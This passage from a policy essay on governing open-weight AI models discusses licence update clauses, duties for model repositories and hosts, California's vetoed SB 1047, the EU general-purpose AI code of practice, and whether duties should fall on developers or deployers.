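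Later terms dropped both rules. The successor to the Stable Diffusion licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), came out three months later without the requirement. Google had removed the users' duty from its *Gemma Terms of Use* by 24 March 2025, and the terms now provide only that Google may update Gemma from time to time.

Stable Diffusion versions 1.x kept the original licence, while versions 2.x and XL are under its successor, according to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*. The clause evidently had little effect on the people who kept using an old, lightly filtered version to make explicit images.

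The wording was also hard to apply. It is unclear whether Stable Diffusion 2 was the "latest version" of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a different model, and a user whose computer could not run a newer model could argue that switching was unreasonable. The original licence also required anyone who passed the model on to include its use restrictions as an enforceable provision, but Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, points out that the licence did not specify who could enforce them. Google still reserves the right to restrict use that breaks its terms "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do this on an offline computer.

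A narrower clause might be more useful. It could apply only to businesses, take effect only when the developer announces a serious flaw, and let the business choose between switching to new weights and adding another adequate protection, such as a filter. Companies with lawyers would probably comply. But the clause would limit how people may use the model, so the developer might lose the CRA's lighter treatment of open-source software.

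### Duties for repositories and hosts

A repository such as Hugging Face can remove a model or attach a warning much faster than a developer can contact every user. Lawmakers could require it to act on a notice from the developer or an authority, and to block new uploads of the same file. The repository can easily recognise an exact copy because identical files have the same digital fingerprint.

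Recognising a derivative is much harder. Statistical tests can show whether two models have a common origin, and a single comparison takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole platform with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models merged from several others, or when uploaders deliberately hide a model's origin. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights, but compression or further training may make it undetectable. Platforms already have trouble finding models that break their own rules. It is therefore realistic to require them to remove named files and known derivatives, but not to find every derivative.

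Companies that run open models for customers can do more, because they control the copy their customers use. A law could require them to install a repaired version or an equivalent protection within a set time, and to keep enough records to investigate abuse. These duties would not reach a customer who rents a bare machine and installs the weights privately, unless the machine's owner inspected what its customers were running. Such inspections would seriously intrude on the many customers who do nothing wrong.

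Integrators already have to handle vulnerabilities in their own products under the CRA. They mainly lack timely information about the model, so requiring developers to notify them would help them more than giving them another duty.

### California's vetoed bill

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed after the governor's veto in September 2024, so nobody has tested its rules. It is still a helpful example because it distinguished copies of a model that the developer controls from those it does not.

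| Developer's duty under the bill | Did it extend to copies held by others? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down promptly | No |
| Protect the model against unauthorised access and unsafe modification | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Take reasonable care to build in appropriate safeguards before release | Yes |
| Refrain from release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |

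The shutdown duty covered only "derivatives" that the developer controlled. An unmodified copy on someone else's computer counted as a derivative, so the developer had to shut it down only if they controlled it. This wording avoided a duty to shut down every copy, which would in effect have banned publishing weights.

The rule on release had no such limit. A developer could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's testing plan had to cover what people might do by modifying the model. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on very extensive further training would have become a developer with the same duties.

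The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook. Other models covered by the bill did not count as another source, so a developer could not have pointed to a competitor's equally large model. OpenAI's argument that other open models were about as capable would therefore have helped it only if those models were below the bill's size and cost thresholds.

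Owners of large computing clusters also had to be able to switch off the resources a customer used to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped a large operation in a data centre, but a criminal running downloaded weights on a few rented processors would have stayed well below the threshold.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under Measure 4.2, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises it, signatories decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 5.1, they take appropriate safety measures throughout the model's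 life, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

The decision under Measure 4.2 matters much more for open weights, because few of the later measures remain available after release. The risks would have to be acceptable even if nobody installed an update.

Publishing a model as open source does not exempt its developer from the safety chapter. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption for open-source models concerns transparency, and models with systemic risk do not qualify for it. On copyright, open-source developers only have to warn users about infringement in the documentation, while other developers must prohibit it in their usage policies, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A similar warning about outdated versions would avoid some of the problems of a licence clause.

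Another provision could make compliance cheaper for developers, including small ones, that build on open models. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory does not need an independent evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A company usually has the information to show this only for its own models, or potentially for open ones. However, models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how easily someone can remove their safeguards.

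The code has limited reach among developers of open-weight models. The European Commission lists Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act if it covers their models. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

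### Should the duty fall on developers or deployers?

One reason to concentrate duties on the release decision is that nobody controls every copy afterwards. The developer also knows more about the model than later users do, and people harmed by misuse never agreed to the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls developers the first line of defence and argues that openness should include care in releasing a model, but describes safeguards built into open models as still at an early stage.

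The opposing view is that such duties would have definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. Open weights let outside researchers study advanced models and make people less dependent on a few companies. If every release required a million-dollar test, only large companies could publish models. Casper and colleagues, who want better safeguards, acknowledge that it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power. A national rule might also achieve little if attackers can download an equally capable model from a country without such a rule.

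On this view, duties belong with deployers, the businesses that put a model to use. A deployer knows whether the model will sort letters or advise patients, can see what goes wrong and can change the product. The argument is persuasive for accidents and prompt injections, but in deliberate misuse the deployer may be the attacker, who will not carry out any duty. Only people who act earlier, or who control a service the attacker needs, can help then.

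The two sides are therefore partly talking about different harms. For most open models, duties on deployers and notices from developers seem sufficient, and a heavy release test would mainly burden useful work. The case for a release duty is strong for the few models that could help someone cause mass casualties once their safeguards are removed, because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

A foreign developer may publish a similar model some months later, which weakens this case, but those months can still be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, its developer could first offer it to software manufacturers as a served model, so that they can fix many of the flaws it finds before attackers can download the weights.
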